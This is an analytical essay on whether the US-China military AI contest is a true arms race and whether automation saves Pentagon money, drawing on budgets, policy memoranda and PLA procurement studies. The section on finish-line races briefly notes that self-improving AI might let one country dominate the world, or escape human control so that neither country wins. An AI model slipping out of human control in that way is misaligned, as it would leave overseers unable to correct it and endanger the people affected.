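# The US-China AI race in defence policy, and whether military automation frees resources

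## How rivalry with China and the promise of savings shaped US military AI policy

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise need a person's eyes and judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph, drafting a report or suggesting which target to strike first. US officials have backed it heavily since the mid-2010s. They have defended fast adoption (putting a technology into routine use, as distinct from inventing it) on the grounds that the United States is in a race with China, so speed matters most, and that automating military work frees money and people for other capabilities.

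Both claims concern the US Department of Defense, also called the Pentagon. In September 2025 President Donald Trump gave it a second name, the Department of War, which its newer documents use. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, points out that a formal change needs an act of Congress. In September 2026 Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office that November, but its programmes continued as before.

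Those programmes cover office work, intelligence and fighting. For office work, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial chatbots, in December 2025. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) gives a more efficient workforce as one of the platform's aims. In intelligence, software sorts through imagery, signals and reports faster than analysts can. In fighting, it helps commanders plan campaigns, find targets and control drones. US commands use the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, for both intelligence and fighting, to combine sensor data and to find and rank targets.

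Accounts differ on how much the US military relies on AI in combat. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that AI is central to American warfare, because Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. In November 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, described a more limited role. He said the military was still conservative in its use of AI in war and that targets depended more on intelligence reports, satellite imagery and human investigation, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*. His account warrants some caution because the Pentagon had not yet released its findings on a strike that killed more than 100 people at an Iranian girls'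 school, and planners of that strike had used an AI targeting system.

Any saving from AI would have to come from a Pentagon budget with four main parts. Congress authorised $855.7 billion for the Pentagon in the 2026 fiscal year, according to *FY2026 NDAA*, a summary by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research arm. Of that, $193.2 billion is for military personnel, mostly pay and allowances, and $291.5 billion is for operation and maintenance, which covers fuel, repairs, training and most civilian salaries. Another $161.7 billion is for procurement, the buying of finished weapons and equipment, and $145.7 billion is for research, development and testing. Construction, housing and other accounts make up the rest. People and day-to-day running therefore take about 57 per cent of the money, and buying and developing weapons about 36 per cent. The White House (2026) expects pay,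 allowances and the related tax savings to average more than $90,000 for enlisted personnel and $155,400 for officers in fiscal 2027. The claim that AI will save money is appealing because even a small reduction in the first two accounts would pay for a good deal in the other two.

### From the Third Offset to the AI Action Plan

US defence officials were worried about China before the current enthusiasm for AI. In 2014 the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, and his deputy, Robert Work, began what became the Third Offset Strategy. In Pentagon usage, an "offset" is a technological lead that makes up for an opponent's numbers. Nuclear weapons offset Soviet numbers in the 1950s, and precision weapons and stealth did so from the 1970s. By 2014 China and Russia also had accurate missiles, and Work looked to autonomy, AI and closer teamwork between people and machines for the next lead.

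In April 2017 Robert Work set up Project Maven, whose first job was to label objects in drone video. Analysts had far more footage than they could watch, and Work wanted to reduce their workload and get more intelligence from the video. Saving analysts' time was therefore part of the case from the start, but nobody proposed turning that time into budget savings.

Three months later, China's State Council published a national plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That date has recurred in American speeches since. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as chairman and Work as his deputy. The Pentagon published its first AI strategy in February 2019, a day after a White House order on AI (Department of Defense, *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy*,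 2019).

The commission delivered its final report in March 2021, and Work explained it to reporters on 9 April. In Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he says US technical predominance is under severe threat from China, for the first time since the Second World War. He wanted leadership from the top, a steering committee to clear obstacles, AI teams at every regional and functional command, and the foundations for widespread use of AI in place by 2025. He also wanted more money for AI research, about $8 billion a year. The commission judged China to be a little ahead in fielding applications at scale, and Work thought the American weakness was in adoption, where a lead in laboratories does not help much.

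He used the word "competition" throughout. President Joe Biden's administration kept to the same course. The Pentagon merged several bodies into a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office at the end of 2021 and issued a new AI adoption strategy in 2023. In October 2024 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, launched a presidential memorandum on AI with a speech to officers at the National Defense University (Sullivan, 2024, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*).

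The language of rivalry grew stronger in July 2025, when the Trump White House titled its AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. The plan instructed the Pentagon to drive AI adoption. In August the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, cited that instruction as his reason for moving the AI office under Michael, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Congress also supported adoption, but with more conditions. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* notes that both chambers' drafts of the 2026 defence authorisation act told the Pentagon to adopt commercial AI and to set up governance rules and teams to assess the models.

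### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

The fullest official statement of the claim that military AI is a race is "Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War", a six-page memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 and the Pentagon published three days later (Department of War, 2026). It is unusually blunt for a document of its kind. Hegseth ordered the military to become an "AI-first" force. He wrote that "this transformation is a race", and later that military AI would remain a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins". He used the word "race" five times, once in the phrase "AI arms race".

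It is less clear whom the United States is racing. Hegseth wrote that the country must build on its lead over "adversaries", but the memorandum's unclassified text does not name China, though its classified annexes may. He said the pace of innovation in the American private sector was fueling the race. Taken literally, this means the Pentagon is trying to keep up with American companies at least as much as with a foreign army.

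Other evidence leaves little doubt that officials have China in mind. A month before, Michael sat on a panel with the admiral who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific. The transcript, the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design* (2025), is subtitled *Advancing AI for Competitive Advantage Over China*. Hegseth's launch speech at SpaceX in Texas was more combative than the memorandum. Asianet Newsable's *US to become AI-first warfighting force to ensure military lead* quotes him contrasting an American "peacetime science fair" with adversaries "running a wartime arms race".

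Seven "pace-setting projects" are supposed to show the new tempo. Each has a single leader, who reports progress monthly, and each owed a first demonstration to users within six months. Hegseth grouped them under the same three areas of work:

| Area | Project | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting | Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology firms try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Fighting | Agent Network | AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of several steps, help manage battles from campaign planning to the strike |
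| Fighting | Ender's Foundry | Better and faster simulation of combat |
| Intelligence | Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons in hours rather than years |
| Intelligence | Project Grant | Deterrence moves from fixed postures to "dynamic pressure" |
| Office work | GenAI.mil | All three million staff get access to leading commercial models |
| Office work | Enterprise Agents | A method for building agents that handle administrative work |

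By May 2026 the AI office had rolled out one of these seven projects, GenAI.mil, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). That portal had opened a month before the memorandum. The office, then abbreviated CDAO, reported that it had started Agent Network with Indo-Pacific Command, which would command US forces in a war with China, and planned a first set of targeting agents within a year. Project Grant's description is so vague that an outsider could hardly tell whether it had succeeded.

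The rest of the memorandum is about removing delay. Hegseth told the AI office to arrange with suppliers for new models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of "blockers" includes data restrictions, security authorisations, contracting rules, and testing and certification. Most engineers would consider testing and certification a safeguard. He ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfectly aligned systems (systems that do not quite do what their users intend). He also required contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a model.

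According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), the Pentagon's new AI strategy is its third in four years and has much in common with the Biden administration's 2023 version, which also called for rapid adoption of commercial models. The new strategy sets out far more specific steps and does not mention ethical use.

Hegseth said less about money than about speed, and nothing about savings. He wanted troops to be "more lethal and efficient", but he set no target for hours, posts or dollars saved. The measures he ordered are deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact. For funding he named existing AI programmes, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", and wider freedom to withhold money from budgets inside the department, which he called the Joint Acceleration Reserve. The bill, the budget law of July 2025, provided $156.2 billion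 for defence as a whole, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*. Hegseth did not specify whose budgets would lose money to the reserve, but he warned that the department would review the resources of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

The Pentagon's main AI strategy directs money towards AI. That does not refute the savings claim, since an organisation can spend now to save later. But the strategy does not explain how AI will pay for ships or munitions.

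### Groen's "economic necessity"

The clearest statement of the savings claim came at the same briefing where Work presented the commission's findings. Lieutenant General Michael Groen of the Marine Corps, who directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a predecessor of today's AI office, spoke after him. Defense News reported that the Biden administration had that day proposed $715 billion for defence, a cut after inflation. Groen argued that as budgets tighten, the productivity gains from AI, above all in business processes, become "an economic necessity".

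He argued, roughly, that the Pentagon had to modernise because war was coming to move "at machine speed", but that it would not get enough new money to do so. In his view, AI could make the Pentagon's administration as productive as that of a modern data-driven company, and the gains would ease the shortage. AI was therefore "doubly necessary", for both fighting and the budget. In the transcript that Rev published, he also cites China's aim of dominance in AI by 2030, so his opening statement contains both the claim about China and the claim about savings that officials still use.

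In that statement, Groen did not estimate the savings or cite a Pentagon office that had spent less after adopting AI. His examples were commercial firms. A firm that automates its billing can keep the savings as profit or invest them, whereas the Pentagon spends money that Congress has appropriated for particular purposes. Groen's claim depends on gains in offices becoming money for weapons, but he did not explain how that would happen.

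The squeeze has since gone, at least from the administration's budget request. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request* puts the increase at about 42 per cent. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) puts the request at $1.1 trillion in ordinary yearly funding plus $350 billion in mandatory funding, which comes through separate legislation. Of the total, $413.1 billion would go to procurement and $343.7 billion to research. If Congress provided close to the full request, the Pentagon would hardly need savings from office software to modernise, and the necessity Groen described would be much weaker.

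The claim that automation frees resources survives in a softer form, as a promise of efficiency. Any savings must also cover the cost of adopting AI. In July 2026 the Pentagon gave the consultancy Accenture an $821 million order for work on a single data platform, ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports. The claim of a race with China is in some tension with the promise of savings. Someone who believes in the race will pay heavily to have AI sooner, and the more the Pentagon pays, the more work AI has to replace before it saves anything.

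### The two claims as arguments

Officials usually make each claim in a sentence or two, which hides how much has to be true for it to hold. The race argument, as Hegseth and Work have put it, needs something like these steps:

1. The United States and China are in a contest over military AI that one side will win and the other will lose.
2. China is running the same race: its armed forces are adopting AI for the same ends, and fast enough to threaten the American position.
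3. The side that adopts military AI faster gains an advantage that the slower side cannot easily make up.
4. The danger of adopting too slowly is greater than the dangers of haste, which include faulty systems and a China that speeds up in response.
5. Therefore the Pentagon should put speed ahead of its other aims when it adopts AI.

Someone could accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion, because the fourth compares two kinds of danger and the earlier ones describe only one. The third premise is about adoption, so evidence that American companies build better models than Chinese ones does little to support it.

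The savings argument is Groen's, with the missing step written in:

1. AI can do, or shorten, work that military and civilian staff now do.
2. The time it saves is greater than the time people spend checking its output, correcting it and keeping it running.
3. The Pentagon can turn the time saved into money or posts that it no longer needs, and these are worth more than the AI costs.
4. The Pentagon is able to move that money or those posts to other military capabilities, and does so.
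5. Therefore automating military work frees resources for other capabilities.

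## What "race" and "arms race" mean when applied to AI

The race argument starts from the premise that one side will win and the other will lose. Whether that is true depends on which race an official means, because people use "AI race" for at least four kinds of contest. In an arms race, two rivals each build up arms in response to the other, faster than they otherwise would. In an invention race, companies or countries compete to produce the best model. In an adoption race, they compete to adopt AI sooner and more widely. In a finish-line race, they try to be first to reach something that changes everything after it, usually superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost any mental task.

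| Contest | What winning would be | How long a lead might last |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | More or better weapons than the rival | Until the rival matches them |
| Invention race | The most capable model at a given moment | Weeks or months |
| Adoption race | AI in routine use before the rival manages it | Years, perhaps decades |
| Finish-line race | Reaching superintelligence first | Permanently, if the theory behind it is right |

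Hegseth mixed these meanings in his memorandum. He wrote of an "AI arms race", but most of his orders concern adopting AI. He also set no end to the race, so a country can lead it at a given time but cannot win it.

### How long each lead lasts

Leads in invention are short. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who spent 35 years helping American companies build businesses in China, wrote in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three. In Cursor, a popular tool for programmers, the most-used model changed nearly every month in 2025. Graylin's career may incline him to play down the contest, and an estimate in months depends heavily on the choice of tests. But the think tank Bruegel (2025) also reported that China continues to narrow the gap, though the United States leads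 overall in AI.

A lead of a few months matters even less to armed forces that cannot use new models promptly. Graylin cites reports that planners of the Iran campaign worked with a version of Claude that was 20 months old, because the Pentagon's security approval can take more than a year. If the reports are right, that delay was longer than any of his estimates of the lead in developing models.

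Leads in adoption can last much longer. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses the industrial revolution to argue this in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Between 1830 and 1890, Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per person, while Russia's rose by 7 per cent. China had about a third of the world's manufacturing in 1790 and 6 per cent in 1900. These figures support Work's view that adoption is what counts, but they describe whole economies over several decades. Scharre also expects the larger long-term gains from AI to come from civilian uses, which raise productivity year after year. His history is therefore a weak reason to rush a new model into a military headquarters within 30 days.

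Only the finish-line race could have a permanent winner. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) oppose racing but explain the reasoning behind it in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. AI systems that can do AI research would build better AI systems, which would do the research faster. The country where this happened first might get far ahead before any other country could respond, and some writers think it could take over the world.

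Some doubt that the lead would last. The political scientist James Fearon argues that rivals could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and others expect espionage to make any advantage brief. Graylin points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Unlike an ordinary race, this one could also end with people losing control of the AI and neither country winning.

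People also disagree about where the finish line is. Rendall and colleagues note that a few writers believe artificial general intelligence, AI that matches competent people at most mental tasks, has already arrived, while others put it years away. An official who defends quicker adoption by saying that the winner takes everything is treating adoption as a race with a finish line, but giving staff a chatbot a few months earlier has little to do with who builds superintelligence.

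### Richardson's equations

The standard mathematical model of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician, meteorologist and pacifist who studied the causes of war. It has one equation for each country, as in the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast those levels change. The reaction terms, k and l, measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The fatigue terms, a and b, measure how much the cost of each country's own arms holds it back. The grievance terms, g and h, stand for hostility that would exist even if the other side had no weapons. They are negative when a country is content.

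Suppose both countries have a reaction of 0.5, a fatigue of 1 and a grievance of 10, and time is measured in years. If neither has any arms, each starts adding them at a rate of 10 a year. Once both have 10, the rate is 0.5 × 10 − 10 + 10, which is 5. Once both have 20, it is 10 − 20 + 10, or zero, and they stop building. If they had started at 30, the rate would have been −5 and they would have cut back towards 20, so the rivalry settles at a constant level of arms.

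If the reaction rises to 1.2 on both sides and nothing else changes, each country still adds 10 a year when neither has any arms. When both have 20, each adds 1.2 × 20 − 20 + 10 = 14 a year, and when both have 100, each adds 30. Starting from nothing, each has about 86 after five years and about 320 after ten. They build faster as their stocks grow, and there is no level at which they stop.

Arms settle when fatigue outweighs reaction, meaning that a × b is greater than k × l, and they run away when a × b is smaller. In both examples a × b is 1, so arms settle in the first, where k × l is 0.25, and run away in the second, where it is 1.44.

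Whether two countries are racing does not depend on how much they spend. Two countries with a grievance of 100 and no reaction to each other would each settle at 100, five times the level in the stable example, and neither would be racing. Spending also settles if only one country reacts. If one has a reaction of 1.2 and the other ignores it, with grievance and fatigue as before, the indifferent country settles at 10 and the anxious one at 22. In this model, American alarm about China can produce a runaway race only if China also reacts to American arms and the two reactions together outweigh the cost.

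Two countries can keep arming without hostility. If both are content, with a grievance of −10, but their reactions are 1.2 and they already hold 60 each, they will go on arming. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is "really only defensiveness". This resembles what scholars now call the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind.

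Richardson tried the model on the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Together the four spent £199.2 million in 1909 and £289.0 million in 1913, and the yearly increase grew almost exactly in line with the total, as it would in the runaway case. Richardson was delighted with the fit, but it rests on four points and uses the two sides' combined budgets, so it cannot show who was reacting to whom. Four governments each raising spending for domestic reasons could have produced much the same line.

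### Testing military AI against the definition

Scharre asked whether military AI met the scholarly definition of an arms race, using one that Michael Wallace published in 1979. Under Wallace's definition, two or more countries must raise their military spending at abnormal rates at the same time, because of military competition between them and not for domestic reasons. Their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other, and their capabilities must be roughly comparable. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25 per cent.

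Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions for an arms race on interdependence and comparable capabilities, but that military AI did not meet the condition on spending. He cited a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI-related research and development in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. He concluded that there was no AI arms race, though he thought the competition carried serious risks and that "security dilemma" described it better.

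This test has a gap because Wallace's criterion is a growth rate, while Scharre's figure is AI's share of one country's military spending in one year. AI spending could grow at an arms-race pace and still be a small part of the total. If the $5 billion had grown by 25 per cent every year, it would have reached about $19 billion in fiscal 2026, a little over 2 per cent of the $855.7 billion that Congress authorised. A defender of Scharre's conclusion could reply that Wallace meant total military spending, and that such a small share could hardly drive the total.

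The total may now be moving for other reasons. The administration has requested a 42 per cent increase for fiscal 2027, far above Wallace's threshold. Military AI has grown too. Accenture's $821 million order for a data platform equals about a sixth of the whole 2020 estimate, although it pays for a different kind of work. Chatham House (2026) lists the growth of dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military applications, among the pressures that could reshape the global AI race. Scharre qualified his judgement on the scale of spending with "at least at present", and the figures behind it are now out of date.

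His verdict still holds, though on narrower grounds. The 42 per cent is one country's request for one year, and it covers ships, missiles and aircraft as well as AI. Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth in at least two countries at once, each because of the other. China's published defence budget has no line for AI, so nobody can test both sides from public figures. Chatham House also describes many countries building their own AI because they fear depending on others, which is a different cause from two rivals matching each other's weapons. The United States and China could be entering an ordinary arms race in which AI is a small item, but the spending since 2025 does not show that they are in an AI arms race.

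### Is AI the kind of thing states can race to stockpile?

Another objection, made by Scharre, is that AI is not a weapon at all but is more like electricity, the internal combustion engine or computer networks. Economists call these general-purpose technologies because they are used across the whole economy. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t an Arms Race*, describe machine learning as a set of tools for tasks ranging from recognising objects in pictures to composing symphonies. They ask what countries are supposed to be racing towards, and find it far from clear what "winning" would mean.

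In CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, James Lewis writes that people could tell who was ahead in earlier arms races by counting battleships, missiles or bombs, even if the count did not show whether a navy could use its ships well. He argues that AI has no such unit, and that there are so many statistics that a careful selection can support any story.

Justin Sherman, in Nextgov's *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'* (2019), disputed the idea that only one side gains from advances in AI. Chinese companies had invested billions of dollars in American AI firms, American companies relied on Chinese manufacturing, and researchers in the two countries wrote papers together. A system that got better at predicting cancer could help patients in both countries.

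Parts of this case are now out of date. By 2026 Graylin was describing two industries separating under American export controls. In 2019 Pascal and Hwang expected AI to bring only incremental improvements to drones, existing weapons and battlefield awareness for the foreseeable future. That forecast may have been too cautious, given Claude's part in the Iran campaign.

The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology counts against calling the whole contest an "AI arms race", but states can still race to build particular weapons that use AI. The internal combustion engine was also a general-purpose technology, and states competed to build the tanks and aircraft that ran on it. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025), a set of essays in the journal *Geopolitics*, describes overlapping competitions instead of a single race, in areas such as nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and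 air warfare, each of which AI intensifies. That seems a better description, and it would require officials to specify which competition they mean.

Stefka Schmid and her co-authors prefer a different name for the contest as a whole. With Daniel Lambach, they studied 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union, and Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, summarise the results. They call what they found a "geopolitical innovation race", in which states compete for technological supremacy while they continue to cooperate. It differs from an arms race in four ways:

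- **Payoffs:** Governments waver between treating AI as a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss and as one in which both can gain.
- **Participants:** Networks of firms, ministries and universities do the competing, where an arms race has states that act as single units.
- **Motives:** Governments want growth and status as well as security.
- **The technology:** They leave the meaning of "AI" open, and mostly present it as a key technology for the economy. Weapons appear only now and then.

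The evidence comes from government strategy papers, which do not record what armed forces bought. The papers that Schmid and colleagues cite in the summary date from 2017 to 2021, before Trump's AI Action Plan. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that the American government and its technology companies have drawn closer since 2025. They also concede in *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a short notice from their research group, PEASEC, that the chances for cooperation they identify are rarely used.

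Their finding on payoffs matters most for the race argument. If both countries can gain from AI, the argument's first premise is false for AI in general. It could still be true for some military uses, because a better American system for finding Chinese ships is a loss for the Chinese navy. "Innovation race" therefore describes the AI industry better than it describes Maven.

### Battleships, the Moon and drones

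The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 is the standard example of an arms race. Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a large battle fleet, and Britain built more ships to stay ahead. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so much better than existing battleships, including Britain's own, that they counted for far less. In 1909 British ministers argued over whether to build four or six more, and ended up with eight. Britain was still ahead when war came, but it had to spend money every year to stay there and never reached a point where it had won. Even this example does not fit the premise that an arms race is a contest one side wins.

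The race to the Moon does fit, because it had a finish line that everyone could see, and the United States crossed it first in July 1969. But victory brought prestige and no power over the Soviet Union, which went on building missiles and space stations. Graylin would like the United States to treat AI as a new Space Race because the old one benefited everyone, and he lists GPS, Teflon and the forerunner of the internet. These are poor examples, since Teflon dates from 1938 and the Pentagon paid for the other two. The Soviet government also kept its lunar programme secret and denied having one, so silence from China would be weak evidence that it is not racing.

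Drones are the military use of AI that comes closest to an arms race, because they are weapons and people can count them. It is harder to establish why governments are buying them. In November 2026 Emil Michael said that the United States had been unprepared for drone warfare, a lesson that comes from wars already under way. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how such wars could draw in the great powers. In its account, armies develop AI weapons under the pressure of fighting, the weapons spread, and demand for them speeds up arms racing between larger states. The paper treats this as the first of two steps that are "not equally secure", the second being that faster arms racing raises the risk of war between great powers.

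In Richardson's terms, the Pentagon is reacting to China if it buys drones to match Chinese production, but not if it buys them because of what it saw in Ukraine. China might respond to the American purchases in either case. A rising drone budget is therefore not enough to show an arms race. That would also take evidence that each country's orders go up because of the other's.

### The reply that the rivalry is real

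Critics of the phrase mostly accept that the two countries are rivals. Sherman had no doubt that they were in an era of great-power competition. Lewis writes that neither is willing to compromise or enter security negotiations. Diehl and Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, deny that the contest is a classic arms race but say an AI competition is clearly recognisable. Pascal and Hwang want the United States to outpace its rivals in military and intelligence uses of AI.

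A supporter of the Pentagon's policy can fairly say that much of the dispute is about a word. If AI helps Chinese forces find targets faster, the crews of American ships within range of Chinese missiles face the same danger whether scholars call the contest an arms race or an innovation race.

This gives the United States a reason to compete, but whether speed should come first depends on the kind of contest. Putting speed first makes sense if the contest has a finish line and the first side to cross it keeps the prize. In an arms race, a government also has to consider how its rival will respond, because buying a system that the rival quickly matches gives it no advantage. In an adoption race, the side that moves first can still fall behind if its people cannot use the systems or do not trust them.

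Some people who want the United States to win the AI race think it depends on more than speed. The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence*, by a member of the council's GeoTech Commission, lists six fields that matter: innovation, supply chains, energy, government adoption and oversight, talent, and alliances. He says that no single measure captures the race. Hegseth's claim that "speed wins" relies on one measure, and the existence of a rivalry does not show that it is the right one.

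## Whether China is running the same race

The second premise of the race argument is that China's armed forces are adopting AI for the same purposes as the American ones, and fast enough to threaten the American position. Public evidence supports the claim about purposes well. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), which includes China's navy, air force and missile force, has asked suppliers for many of the same things that the Pentagon wants. The evidence on speed is much weaker, because it shows what the PLA has tried to buy but very little of what its units use.

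### The PLA's plan for "intelligentised" war

Chinese planners divide military modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gave units armoured vehicles and other modern machines, and the PLA announced in 2020 that it had "basically achieved" this stage. Informatisation links the machines through networks, on the theory that the side with better information wins. Intelligentisation adds AI and autonomous systems, which Chinese writers expect to take over much of the fighting. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) found that the term "intelligentisation" first appeared in China's 2015 defence white paper. They work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre that has produced most of the public evidence on this subject.

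The 2015 paper came out a year after Hagel and Work began the Third Offset Strategy, so China may have been reacting to American plans, though the timing does not prove it. According to CSET, the PLA regards the United States as both a "strong enemy" and a role model for developing AI.

Xi Jinping made intelligentisation a major priority in 2020, but his deadlines are much further off than Hegseth's 30 days for new models. The PLA is supposed to finish mechanising and informatising by 2027, and Stokes (2024) cites Xi's later goals of basically completing modernisation by 2035 and having a "world-class" military by mid-century. When Fedasiuk and colleagues wrote, parts of the PLA were flying drones and sharing data across networks while others were still replacing towed guns with self-propelled ones.

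*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains how AI fits into Chinese plans for fighting. The Pentagon thinks China's main theory of war is probably "system destruction", which means paralysing an enemy by hitting the communications, sensors and command posts that hold its forces together. The PLA first has to know which of these matter most, so its concept of "multi-domain precision warfare" uses AI to combine data from many sensors, identify weak points and help commanders strike them. In a war over Taiwan, the target might be a radar aircraft or a satellite link that American ships depend on.

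US commands use the Maven Smart System for similar work. On purpose, then, the two militaries are close.

### What the purchasing records show

Fedasiuk and colleagues collected 66,207 notices that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public contract awards for equipment, ranging from toilet seats to combat drones. They searched the awards for words such as "intelligent" and "unmanned", removed false matches, and found 343 contracts related to AI or autonomy, 1.9 per cent of the awards.

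| Use | Contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft | 121 | 35% |
| Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 63 | 18% |
| Maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% |
| Everything else, including training, command and target recognition | 92 | 27% |

They used that 1.9 per cent to estimate how much the PLA spends on AI. China's official defence budget was $209 billion, and about 41 per cent of it, or $86 billion, went on equipment. Taking 1.9 per cent of $86 billion gives $1.6 billion a year. They call this a floor, since the most expensive projects are probably secret. But the true figure could be lower, because 1.9 per cent is AI's share of the number of contracts. The average AI contract with a stated price was worth only $240,000, and if the PLA's other contracts were bigger, AI's share of the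 money was smaller.

*Harnessed Lightning* puts Chinese military spending on AI about level with American spending, using a ceiling of $2.7 billion for China from earlier CSET work. It cites estimates that the Pentagon spent $800 million to $1.3 billion on AI in 2020, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. But a third of the Chinese contracts were for vehicles, so it is fairer to add the two American figures, which gives $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. Lower prices in China would offset some of the difference between the two countries.

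A later study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices with a stated value totalled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, hardly more than in 2020. The number of notices rose 20 per cent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024 (the study gives 16 per cent), and their value rose 12.5 per cent. The rise in value is a little above the 10 per cent that Wallace took as the mark of an arms race, although he meant a country's whole military budget. The figures show steady growth from a small base, and they cover only the spending that outsiders can see.

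The same study found that 1,560 organisations had won at least one contract. Of the 338 that won two or more, nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. State-owned companies and research institutions close to the military still made up eleven of the top fifteen suppliers. For years, Beijing has encouraged civilian firms to work for the armed forces under a policy called military-civil fusion, and the PLA now buys from young technology companies much as the Pentagon buys from Palantir.

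Probasco and colleagues studied an earlier stage of buying, gathering more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 in which PLA units described what they wanted. Many requests are vague or cover several tasks, so the researchers reported where they cluster instead of counting them by category. Many were for finding ships and submarines, and others for tracking satellites, both areas of American strength. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to translate Ukrainian, or to make and detect deepfakes. Most budgets were small and many suppliers had three to six months to deliver, which suggests the projects were experiments. None of the requests was for a major weapons system.

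More recent requests name particular chatbots. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes a unit that wanted a system built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to translate, answer questions, draft documents and analyse flight paths. Apart from the flight-path analysis, these uses are close to what GenAI.mil offers American staff. Another unit wanted DeepSeek's model to help command a group of unmanned vehicles.

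It is hard to say how common such requests are. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of documents in six months of 2025 that called for tools based on DeepSeek. Reuters saw a dozen tenders that year that indicated use of DeepSeek and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen model, according to its report in Taipei Times (2025). BusinessWorld's version of the report adds that Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen.

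Some Chinese officers also expect AI to save resources. Fedasiuk and colleagues quote two PLA logistics officers who wrote that big data and cloud computing would make large reserves of supplies unnecessary, since materials could go where and when they were needed. Groen, by contrast, was predicting more productive offices.

### What outsiders cannot see

These records leave out a great deal. About a quarter of the 2020 notices were confidential or secret, and CSET could learn little about them. The later studies use only public documents, which the PLA publishes partly to attract companies that have not worked for it before. These studies probably understate PLA spending and overstate the share that goes to small experiments.

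A request also does not show that anything worked. Probasco and colleagues had no information on how well the systems performed, and they left measuring adoption to others. They also withheld references to individual requests, which are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check their reading. McFaul and Bresnick conclude that CSET's work "leaves little doubt" that the PLA is moving quickly to develop and deploy military AI, but they concede earlier in the article that public documents cannot support comprehensive claims about adoption. That limitation matters more here than their conclusion, because the race argument is about adoption.

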